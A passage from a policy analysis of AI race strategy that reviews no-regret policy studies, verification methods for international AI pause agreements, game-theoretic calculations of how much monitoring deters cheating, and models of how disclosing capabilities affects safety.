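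This revision also shows why it helps to vary inputs together. In an online supplement, Gan varies several inputs one at a time and finds that compute growth and the monitoring cost matter most for how long an agreement lasts. In the main example, halving only the monitoring cost prolongs an agreement that could have started anyway. If only the follower changes, so that it has the leader's compute and no diffusion, no agreement can start. An analyst has to change both to find that a low monitoring cost makes an agreement possible between countries with equal compute, a combination Gan works out separately.

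### From water planning to AI races

Robust decision making has a longer record in other fields. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, applied it to water planning and climate policy, where past conditions have become a poor guide to future ones. Military planning is a closer precedent for AI competition. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, used the method to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures.

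No comparable study of an AI race seems to have been published, and existing proposals for one only sketch the model. Gan supplies several parts of such a study, including a working model, a list of policies and results under different assumptions. It would still need a large set of runs that vary the inputs together, followed by a search for the conditions under which each policy fails.

Policies for an AI race are probably harder to test than policies for managing a river. Water planners may disagree about future rainfall and demand, but they can check their reservoir models against records of past flows. Modelers of AI races disagree about the equations themselves. In Tan's model, fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain anyone, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it often does. No choice of inputs to one model will reproduce the other.

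An analyst could deal with this by running each policy in several models and treating the choice of model as one more input. PRIM might then show that a policy's failures cluster in one model or under one closure rule. But it is difficult to translate a policy from one model to another. A pause lasts 12 months in one of Gan's simulations, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, which has no calendar time, it is a single choice between racing and pausing. Treating these as the same policy is an assumption that may affect the result.

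More runs also cannot reveal a race that nobody has modeled. None of Gan's simulations includes a third country, sabotage, or a company that defies its own government. Lempert and colleagues hope for a set of futures wide enough that one of them will be close to whatever happens. Inviting people to imagine surprises helps widen the set, but it adds only the futures those people can imagine.

Gaps are also likely for institutional reasons. Popper describes how the Pentagon prepares shared scenarios for its planning. The process is costly and every service has to approve the result, so afterward nobody wants to reopen it, and people overlook any uncertainty the scenarios left out. The same could easily happen with a set of AI races negotiated among several agencies. Popper also warns that even people who understand a model gradually forget the assumptions that modelers stated openly at the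 start to keep the computation manageable.

### What a count of runs means

The pause agreement failed in 35% of the runs above, but that figure depends on the analyst's choice to sample lags up to 24 months, so it is not the probability that the agreement would fail. If the analyst had stopped at 12 months, the agreement would have failed in 70% of the runs, even though the two countries were the same. Coverage and density also depend on the sampling. If more of the runs had involved followers with nearly as much compute as the leader, the box for lags below 7.3 months would have missed a larger share of the failures.

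Popper notes that people can exploit this. By adding redundant data and model runs, one side in an argument can crowd out the others.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. To do this without treating counts as probabilities, an analyst can work backward and calculate how likely the failure conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice. In the invented example from the first section, a treaty scores 90 if the rival keeps agreements and 30 if it cheats, while a crash program scores 50 and 40. The treaty has the higher average score as long as the chance of cheating is below 80%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 20% or 60% can still agree on the treaty if they are willing to judge by averages.

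Lempert and colleagues end their environmental study with a similar comparison. They compare the expected regret of their chosen policy with that of the best alternative in the futures where the chosen policy performs worst.

The break-even probability is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. If cheating under the treaty led to disaster and so scored 0 instead of 30, the crash program would have the higher average once the chance of cheating passed 50%. The officials who put that chance at 60% would then have to switch from the treaty to the crash program.

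## Which policies do strategy studies already recommend in every scenario?

Several groups have used judgment, rather than running a model, to look for AI policies that suit many futures. They describe a few possible futures or strategies and pick steps that seem worth taking whatever happens. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) calls such steps "no-regret." *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses the more cautious label "low-regret" for a list of 23 recommendations.

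### The futures they considered

Two of the studies lay out their futures in a grid. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in *Foreign Affairs*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. The answers combine into eight worlds, each with a different main task for the United States:

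| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reachable | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Reachable | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead and earn other countries' trust |
| 3 | Reachable | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled threats |
| 4 | Reachable | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead well, or hold back |
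| 5 | Out of reach | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and get American systems into wide use |
| 6 | Out of reach | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead, with attention to safety |
| 7 | Out of reach | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own |
| 8 | Out of reach | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

This grid doesn't distinguish a superintelligence that people can control from one that they can't. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control in several worlds, but they suggest treating it as a separate question only once superintelligence is within reach.

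Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), include it from the start. Their report came out of a one-day workshop in March 2025, hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The authors combine five levels of AI progress by 2030, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). That makes 30 futures, from which they chose five:

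- AI stalls near its current level.
- AI advances but stays short of AGI, and society becomes vulnerable because it depends on it.
- Two or more rivals have superintelligence they can control.
- One country or company has superintelligence it can control.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

They favored extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They thought it highly unlikely that superintelligence could be controlled, but kept the two futures in which it is because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

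Other studies consider a narrower range of futures. Fist and colleagues in effect consider two, by asking whether each step would still be worthwhile if automated AI research and its risks never arrived. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Mazarr and Agachi compare six archetypal strategies rather than futures. People with very different plans could support a step that fitted all six strategies, but it could still fail in a race that none of them expected.

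Neither grid has a separate category for whether a rival would keep an agreement, although that was one of the main differences among the race models.

### Which steps recur

Some of the proposals are complete strategies rather than lists. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course AI takes. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it.

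Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without regulating much yet. Governments would build expertise, collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, and write definitions that officials can update quickly.

This table compares the main recommendations of five studies. "Some worlds" means Sullivan and Feldman favor the measure in only part of their grid.

| Measure | Sullivan and Feldman | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Fist and colleagues | Winter and Bullock | Frelinger and Mueller |
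|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attacks and accidents | Some worlds | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Work with allies or other countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Government expertise and monitoring | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Some worlds | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Talks with rivals | Some worlds | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Transparency from AI companies | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
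| More power and data centers at home | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Chip export controls | Some worlds | – | Yes | – | – |
| Verification technology | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Spreading American AI systems abroad | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| No AGI until its risk is tolerable | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Countering a rival's military AI | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Resilience and work with other countries each appear in four of the five studies, but the studies recommend different kinds of work with other countries. Sullivan and Feldman want allies to help democratic systems spread. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. Winter and Bullock propose channels for sharing information with close allies. A government could do any one of these without the others.

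Agreement is even easier at a more general level. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: arrangements in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among rivals to build those arrangements. Someone who wants a crash program and someone who wants a treaty could both accept this, each believing their own policy was the way to achieve both.

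Verification technology appears in only one column, which is odd because many proposals depend on it. Sullivan and Feldman, for instance, say that an agreement on mutual restraint would be fragile partly because verification is difficult.

### Steps that suit only some races

Sullivan and Feldman are the most explicit about which policies depend on a particular future. They would consider a new Manhattan Project in World 1 but expect no need for one in World 2. A single national champion would add little security in World 3, because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built. In World 7, secrecy has little benefit, and openly releasing safe versions of important systems may be better.

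The studies differ most on whether to slow down. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably pace itself in World 2, where it has no close rival. In World 4, they consider restraint somewhat more attractive than usual but risky, since China might race in secret. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would stop anyone from developing AGI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Winter and Bullock reject strict early rules and moratoriums, partly because development could move to countries with less oversight.

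Fist and colleagues fall between these positions. They would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define danger thresholds now. If a company's automated research crossed one, the government would encourage the company to move staff and compute into safety work or useful applications. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, which is why they look for low-regret steps.

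### What "no-regret" means

Taken literally, a no-regret step leaves a country at least as well off in every race as it would be without the step. A low-regret step may prove wasteful, but the loss is never very large. For example, Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If the dangers of AI never appear, the country loses at most roughly that amount, which is less than a thousandth of private American investment in AI in 2024.

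That reasoning works only if the step cannot make the race worse. A step therefore deserves the label only after someone has compared the costs, worked out how rivals would react, and looked for a race in which the step does harm.

#### Costs

The Institute for Progress report gives prices for several steps, including $80 million a year for early warning of new pathogens and $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data center. It does not weigh the steps against each other. Qualified people may also be scarcer than money, since the report says that barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. Its plan includes a consortium, test hardware, prize competitions, a pilot data center and research programs at two agencies, all of which would at first need many of the same people.

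Winter and Bullock expect their measures to impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. This is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory government testing before release, another of their measures. They also argue that the stakes are so high that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. But a government still has to know which steps improve the odds. Someone convinced that a moratorium would improve them could use the same argument to support one, which Winter and Bullock oppose.

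#### The rival's reaction

Whether chip export controls count as recommended in every scenario depends heavily on which futures an analyst considers. According to Fist and colleagues, American companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and tighter controls could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold. Combined with measures against theft and copying, tighter controls might extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. The longer lead could allow more time for safety work and would give Washington leverage in negotiations.

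They explain in detail how Chinese companies get around the existing controls, for example through smuggling and foreign cloud services. They do not discuss how China might respond to tighter controls, such as by building its own chips faster or refusing to negotiate. Sullivan and Feldman judge that controls would be essentially useless if China had its own supply of advanced chips. They add that in World 7, controls could in extreme cases even hurt the United States in the contest to spread its systems abroad. So the same measure is low-regret in one study and structure-dependent in another.

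Fist and colleagues are more careful about rivals when they recommend transparency. They ask whether publishing technical measurements would help China and conclude that leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the information. They would withhold details of new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

#### A race in which the step does harm

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's overview matches each scenario with its own response, which makes it easy to miss what a response would do in another scenario. They suggest promoting AI adoption if AI stalls. But if AI advances but falls short of AGI, heavy adoption is part of the problem, because people gradually lose their role in decisions and society comes to depend on systems that may fail together. Their final recommendations partly address this by encouraging the use of reliable AI while limiting it in areas such as nuclear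 launch.

Even resilience can do harm in at least one race model. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If two states are equal, and losing control is a loss of 2 while a safe win is a gain of 1, a mutual pause is stable. Each state can expect 0.5 from the pause, since each has an even chance of winning safely.

Now suppose better defenses reduce the harm from losing control to 1.5. A mutual pause is possible only when that harm is above about 1.6, so both states race. Each has half of an 85% chance of winning safely, worth 0.425, and a 15% chance of losing 1.5, so its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.225 = 0.2. Both states are worse off than they were under the pause. If they had already been racing, though, the same defenses would have raised each state's expected payoff from 0.125 to 0.2.

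The example probably exaggerates the danger. Better cybersecurity and pandemic defenses may do little against an uncontrolled superintelligence. If so, they would hardly affect a government's decision to race for one. Resilience still looks like a good policy in most races, but calling it "no-regret" is too strong.

### How independent is the agreement?

The agreement rests on expert judgment. Sullivan and Feldman reasoned through their eight worlds themselves, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on the discussion at their workshop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants facing a fictional robot insurgency prioritized resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a response plan prepared in advance. The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people would want in one crisis.

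*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to testing resilience. It describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse do different amounts of damage. A country that develops advanced AI late but handles these problems well could eventually gain more than the country that developed it first. Resilience becomes more valuable as the damage grows, but this follows almost directly from the setup, because only the risks and the damage they cause differ between the futures.

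Many of the authors also work together. Frelinger and Mueller, Jackson, and Smith and colleagues all published their work on resilience through RAND, and Mazarr wrote the essay on restraint and resilience for RAND's AGI center. Mueller and Mazarr earlier wrote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) with Iskander Rehman. Jackson builds on work he did with Frelinger, and Predd and Boudreaux helped write both *Infinite Potential* and *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. These publications are therefore better evidence of a shared school of thought than of independent findings.

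The sources behind the call for transparency overlap in a similar way. Fist and colleagues base their list of what companies should disclose partly on findings from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Khan, one of their lead authors, also helped organize or draft the center's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (2026).

The Canadian workshop and the Institute for Progress provide more independent support for resilience. They recommend much the same defenses: more secure software, tighter control over the tools for making biological agents, and earlier detection of new pathogens. These defenses would also help against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics, so they would have some value even without an AI race.

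## Is research on verification worth doing whatever the race?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the means to carry out a slowdown because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

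The statement never mentions verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. But companies and countries could only slow down together if they had some way to check on each other, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out.

People with very different plans think this research is a good hedge. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want the world to build an "off switch" for AI development and eventually use it. They argue that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would be valuable even to people who doubt AI will escape human control, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification program inside a US government project to build AGI, so that the government could still change course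 and negotiate.

### What inspectors would check

The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. As Gan describes it, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and training runs would take place only in audited data centers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four questions:

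1. Does the country have any large AI data centers that it hasn't declared?
2. Do its declared data centers do any work that it hasn't declared?
3. Did the declared work happen as described?
4. Does that work follow the rules? For example, did a model pass the required tests before its release?

A cheater needs only one way to evade inspectors. Suppose power meters would expose 95% of hidden training runs in declared data centers, but intelligence agencies would find only 30% of secret data centers. A sensible cheater would then build a secret data center, and the whole system would have about a 30% chance of catching the cheater.

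These are the main methods, with the readiest first:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centers and compare the chips there with shipment records | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Someone involved in a breach reveals it, or spies discover it | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |
| Power meters | Sensors outside the chips look for the power pattern of training | Promising tests in 2026 |
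| Network taps | Devices record data traffic, which inspectors later compare with the declared work | Designs and pilots |
| Features in chips | Chips count their operations or keep a secure log of their work | Years away |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centers, tracking chip shipments or protecting whistleblowers. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data center computations today, though governments probably could after five years of serious effort.

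Whistleblowers are useful because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government could still confine a breach to a small, closely watched team, and this would become easier as AI took over more of the research.

Features built into chips could eventually give the most precise answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034, barely in time for a pause in 2035 and too late for an earlier one.

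#### Recent tests

Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner, because some would work with existing hardware. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of power monitoring for AI training. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips can detect hidden training in a data center whose operator claims only to be running finished models. The detector looks for the repeated cycle of computation that training produces. Of the many disguises tried, only varying the real work in each cycle weakened detection. Over a long run, the method still caught most disguised training within a day. The result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step.

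*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures more closely, using the current that feeds a single Nvidia chip. But Baker and colleagues estimate that inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices, or far fewer if they accept larger errors.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that takes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning some of the declared work. Amodo is a hardware company that builds these tools, so it is not a neutral judge of the field's prospects.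 The same account describes a more reassuring project, a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification tools and publishes what it finds, including the failures.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt must cover algorithms and data as well as chips, since progress in one could make up for limits on another. Inspectors would then have to check what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

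### How much monitoring would deter a cheat?

Gan treats the pause agreement described earlier as a game, which gives a way to calculate how good the monitoring must be. The pause is meant to last 36 months, and either country can secretly break it. The payoffs are those of Gan's prisoner's dilemma: 2.5 to each country if both pause, 1.0 to each if both race, and 3.2 to a country that breaks the pause while its rival keeps to it, with 0.6 to the rival.

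Monitoring produces evidence of a breach an average of *m* times per month. The *response window*, *w*, is the number of months a country has to act before the breach becomes decisive. If evidence arrives in time, the compliant country restarts its own program and both countries get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than 0.6.

The chance that a cheat escapes detection throughout the window is e^(−*mw*), so the expected payoff from cheating is:

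3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5. That requires e^(−*mw*) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which means:

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

This is the least monitoring that deters a breach. There is also a limit on what the countries will pay. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and in Gan's example monitoring costs each of them 27*m*. They will therefore accept it only if:

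*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The two limits are equal when the response window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, the same threshold used earlier for whether a pause can start. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

The window shrinks during the pause. The gap between the countries' AI stays the same, but their compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster:

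| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What is left of the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the last column falls to 1.0, and the countries might as well race.

Cheaper monitoring makes a large difference. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when the planned restart is too close for a breakout to succeed in time and the game stops applying. If the cost rises by about 74% or more, no agreement can start.

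How long the agreement lasts also depends on how quickly a country can respond to a breach, which better sensors would not improve. If a country needs two months to restart its program after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

These dates, like the 6.89 months, are illustrations. Nobody has worked out what the power meters and network taps of 2026 would cost in the game's units. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing is still a possible outcome of the game, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

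#### Deterrence without much detection

The monitoring in this game is weak. It deters breakouts with only a 32% chance of catching one in time, so an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require monitoring to cost about 71% less than Gan assumes.

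A government might accept those odds if it trusted its rival to calculate expected payoffs, but probably not if it thought its rival reckless or could not survive being wrong. Whether a government with either worry signs an agreement at all may depend on research that makes monitoring cheaper.

The threat to restart can also fail. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan repeats the calculation with the 80% chance from the race simulations, for a race that begins at the start of the pause. A leader who discovers a breach would then rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement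 ends almost at once, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### What a successful pause would achieve

In Gan's simulation, a 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79% if it lasts until both finish. This assumes that both countries comply and continue their safety research. In a full-speed race, the chances are 80% and 99%, respectively. Even if verification shows that neither country is cheating, it can't make the trailing country's program safe after the pause ends.

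Both figures assume a 24-month pause, but in the main example the countries stop paying for monitoring at month 18.9. For the pause to last 24 months, they would need cheaper monitoring or other support, such as a verified commitment to equal safety research, which keeps monitoring going until month 25.5. The 7% risk also depends on the speed of AI progress. If a full-speed leader takes 36 months to reach the final level instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26% risk.

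A short mutual pause reduces the risk only slightly more than a pause by the leader alone. If the danger ends when the first competitor finishes, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, two percentage points lower than if only the leader pauses for 12 months. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken, while a mutual pause can last as long as the agreement holds. Verification is therefore useful mostly because it allows a pause to continue beyond the first year.

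### Races in which the research would be wasted

Verification is useful only if there is an agreement to verify. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms facing a low risk of disaster both prefer to race, so they have no agreement to check. At the other extreme, states in Roussel and colleagues' model can be so afraid of losing control that each pauses whatever the other does. They might still want to monitor each other, but the pause doesn't depend on it.

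A secure lead could also make an agreement unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for this if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security around its models. And if the race ends before the verification tools are ready, the money spent on them will have been wasted.

A government that refuses an agreement today may be refusing because it couldn't tell whether its rival was cheating, and research on verification could change that. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The most common objection, that China or the United States would never agree to a pause, assumes that a government's willingness is fixed. The research can't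 change the mind of a government that wants to win no matter what, but nobody can be sure whether a government is like that until a workable agreement is available.

Some verification research would be useful even without a treaty. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran tests on private data without revealing it to each other. Similar methods could let auditors examine a company's model more closely, or let customers confirm which model they are using. Tools for finding secret military data centers have fewer commercial uses.

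A stag hunt needs less monitoring than Gan's game. In the earlier example, a country that races while its rival pauses gets 1.7, less than the 2.5 from pausing together, so neither country is tempted to cheat. Each needs only enough evidence to believe the other has paused. Simple inspections might be enough, and expensive chip features would add little.

### Near-equal rivals

Verification research matters most when the countries are close. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement with such a follower possible, as the earlier example showed, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

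If the countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. What matters then is how long a lead has to be before it becomes decisive. The middle column gives Gan's results, and the last applies the same formula with monitoring at half the cost:

| Lead that would be decisive | Agreement lasts until | At half the monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Cannot start | Month 10.9 |
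| 9 months | Month 5.7 | Month 19.6 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 | Month 26.2 |

In the first row, there is an agreement only if monitoring is cheaper. In the other rows, cheaper monitoring more than doubles the time available. None of these agreements would come close to the five years of Plan A.

### False confidence and exposed secrets

A verification system that people trust too much can be worse than none. Suppose the two countries in Gan's main example install just enough monitoring to deter a breach, but it works only half as well as they think, and the follower finds out. The chance of catching a breakout is then 17% instead of 32%. Before subtracting monitoring costs, the follower's expected payoff from cheating is 2.8 instead of 2.5. The leader, who keeps the agreement, can expect 0.67, compared with 1.0 from racing.

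Work like Lucid's, which pays people to break verification tools, is valuable mainly because it can expose a weak sensor before anyone signs a treaty. Such a test is worth a lot even though it produces nothing to install.

The other danger is that inspections reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's game leaves this out because its monitoring cost covers only resources. If we add a loss of 0.5 to each country for secrets exposed by inspections, the agreement ends before month six instead of at month 18.9. If the loss is greater than about 0.64, no agreement can start, however willing the countries are to pay for equipment.

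Technical research could reduce how much a country has to reveal during verification. Harack describes a system in which a country's computers produce a code that records exactly which data they used without revealing it. Later, the country brings the data to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The code shows whether the data is the original. The tests run inside the center, and only the results come out. Harack considers the protected computing that current chips offer good enough to start with for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep secrets from the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

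Some verification tools would also give dangerous powers to whoever controls them. Barnett and colleagues list tracking the location and affiliation of important researchers as a possible measure. Chips that report on their own use could also let someone shut them down remotely, and Ansari expects many states to refuse to give any one party that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could easily abuse them.

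### Paying for research and signing an agreement

Most of these harms come from using verification, and a government can fund research on it without committing to use it. If no agreement follows, the government has lost some money and the time of scarce specialists, so the research is close to a robust policy. Signing an agreement is much riskier because it can leave a country waiting while its rival advances. It is also structure-dependent, since its benefit depends on the closure rule, the size of the gap and the rival's intentions.

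This distinction is less clear for tools that take years to install. A government can't wait for a crisis and then get new chip features into every data center within a few months. Companies would have to build the features into ordinary chips long before anyone knew whether there would be an agreement, and the risks to secrets and the disputes over who controls the chips would begin then. Power meters work with existing chips, so the decision to install them can wait. They are less precise, but a government that wants to keep its options open has good reason to fund them first.

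## Does making computing power and capabilities visible reduce the danger?

A country or company can reveal more about its AI program without waiting for an agreement. Labs can report large training runs and publish what their unreleased models can do. Governments can keep registers of data centers and make cloud companies check who rents their chips. None of these steps requires a rival to slow down, so their effect depends on how rivals react to what they learn.

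### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the first American law aimed at frontier AI. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) writes that the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* states that developers must also publish a separate report before they deploy a frontier model.

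SB 53 does not make companies report how much compute they use. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on the largest training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

The European Union's AI Act does cover training runs. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, points out that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while California also requires public ones. The EU's nearest equivalent to a register of data centers is an energy rule that requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their size and energy use.

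China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file their algorithms and a security assessment with the authorities before launching services that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. So a foreign rival learns little from any of these laws about a lab's unreleased models.

### Close rivals and distant rivals

Secrecy about capabilities might be a good thing. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team's capability, meaning its ability to build AI, is fixed at the start and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. They compare three assumptions about what the teams know: nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

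Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 3, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams know nothing, 15% if each knows only its own capability, and 30% if both capabilities are public.

Two pairings show why the last two figures differ:

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
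|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

When capabilities are private, a team judges its chances from its own strength. A strong team expects to be ahead and takes full precautions, while a weaker one takes fewer in case it is behind. When capabilities are public, the leader can see the gap and lowers its safety until a rival with no precautions could only tie. If the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the gap is a full point, the leader can maintain complete safety.

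Public information therefore reduces the pressure to cut safety when rivals learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety when they learn they are close. With these inputs, the added danger from close rivals outweighs the reduction from distant ones. If capability can range up to 10, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk falls both with and without public information, but the ratio between the two grows, with a risk of about 10% with public information and 1% without it.

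The ranking can also reverse within the same model. If the teams are half as hostile and the maximum is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Public information adds the most danger when the teams are bitter rivals and the race depends mainly on skill.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck plays no part in who wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the three assumptions about information but lets luck affect the outcome.

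In the main example, public information is safer when decisiveness is below 6, and private information is safer above it. At 6, a racer level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety. Below 6, cutting corners gains less, so two rivals who know they are close have little reason to do it, and both become much more careful. Racers who know only their own capability respond less, because each expects the gap to be fairly wide.

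The crossover at 6 is specific to one set of inputs. With the same inputs but total decisiveness, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster under both public and private information, so openness again adds no danger. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, so an official using this result would have to guess.

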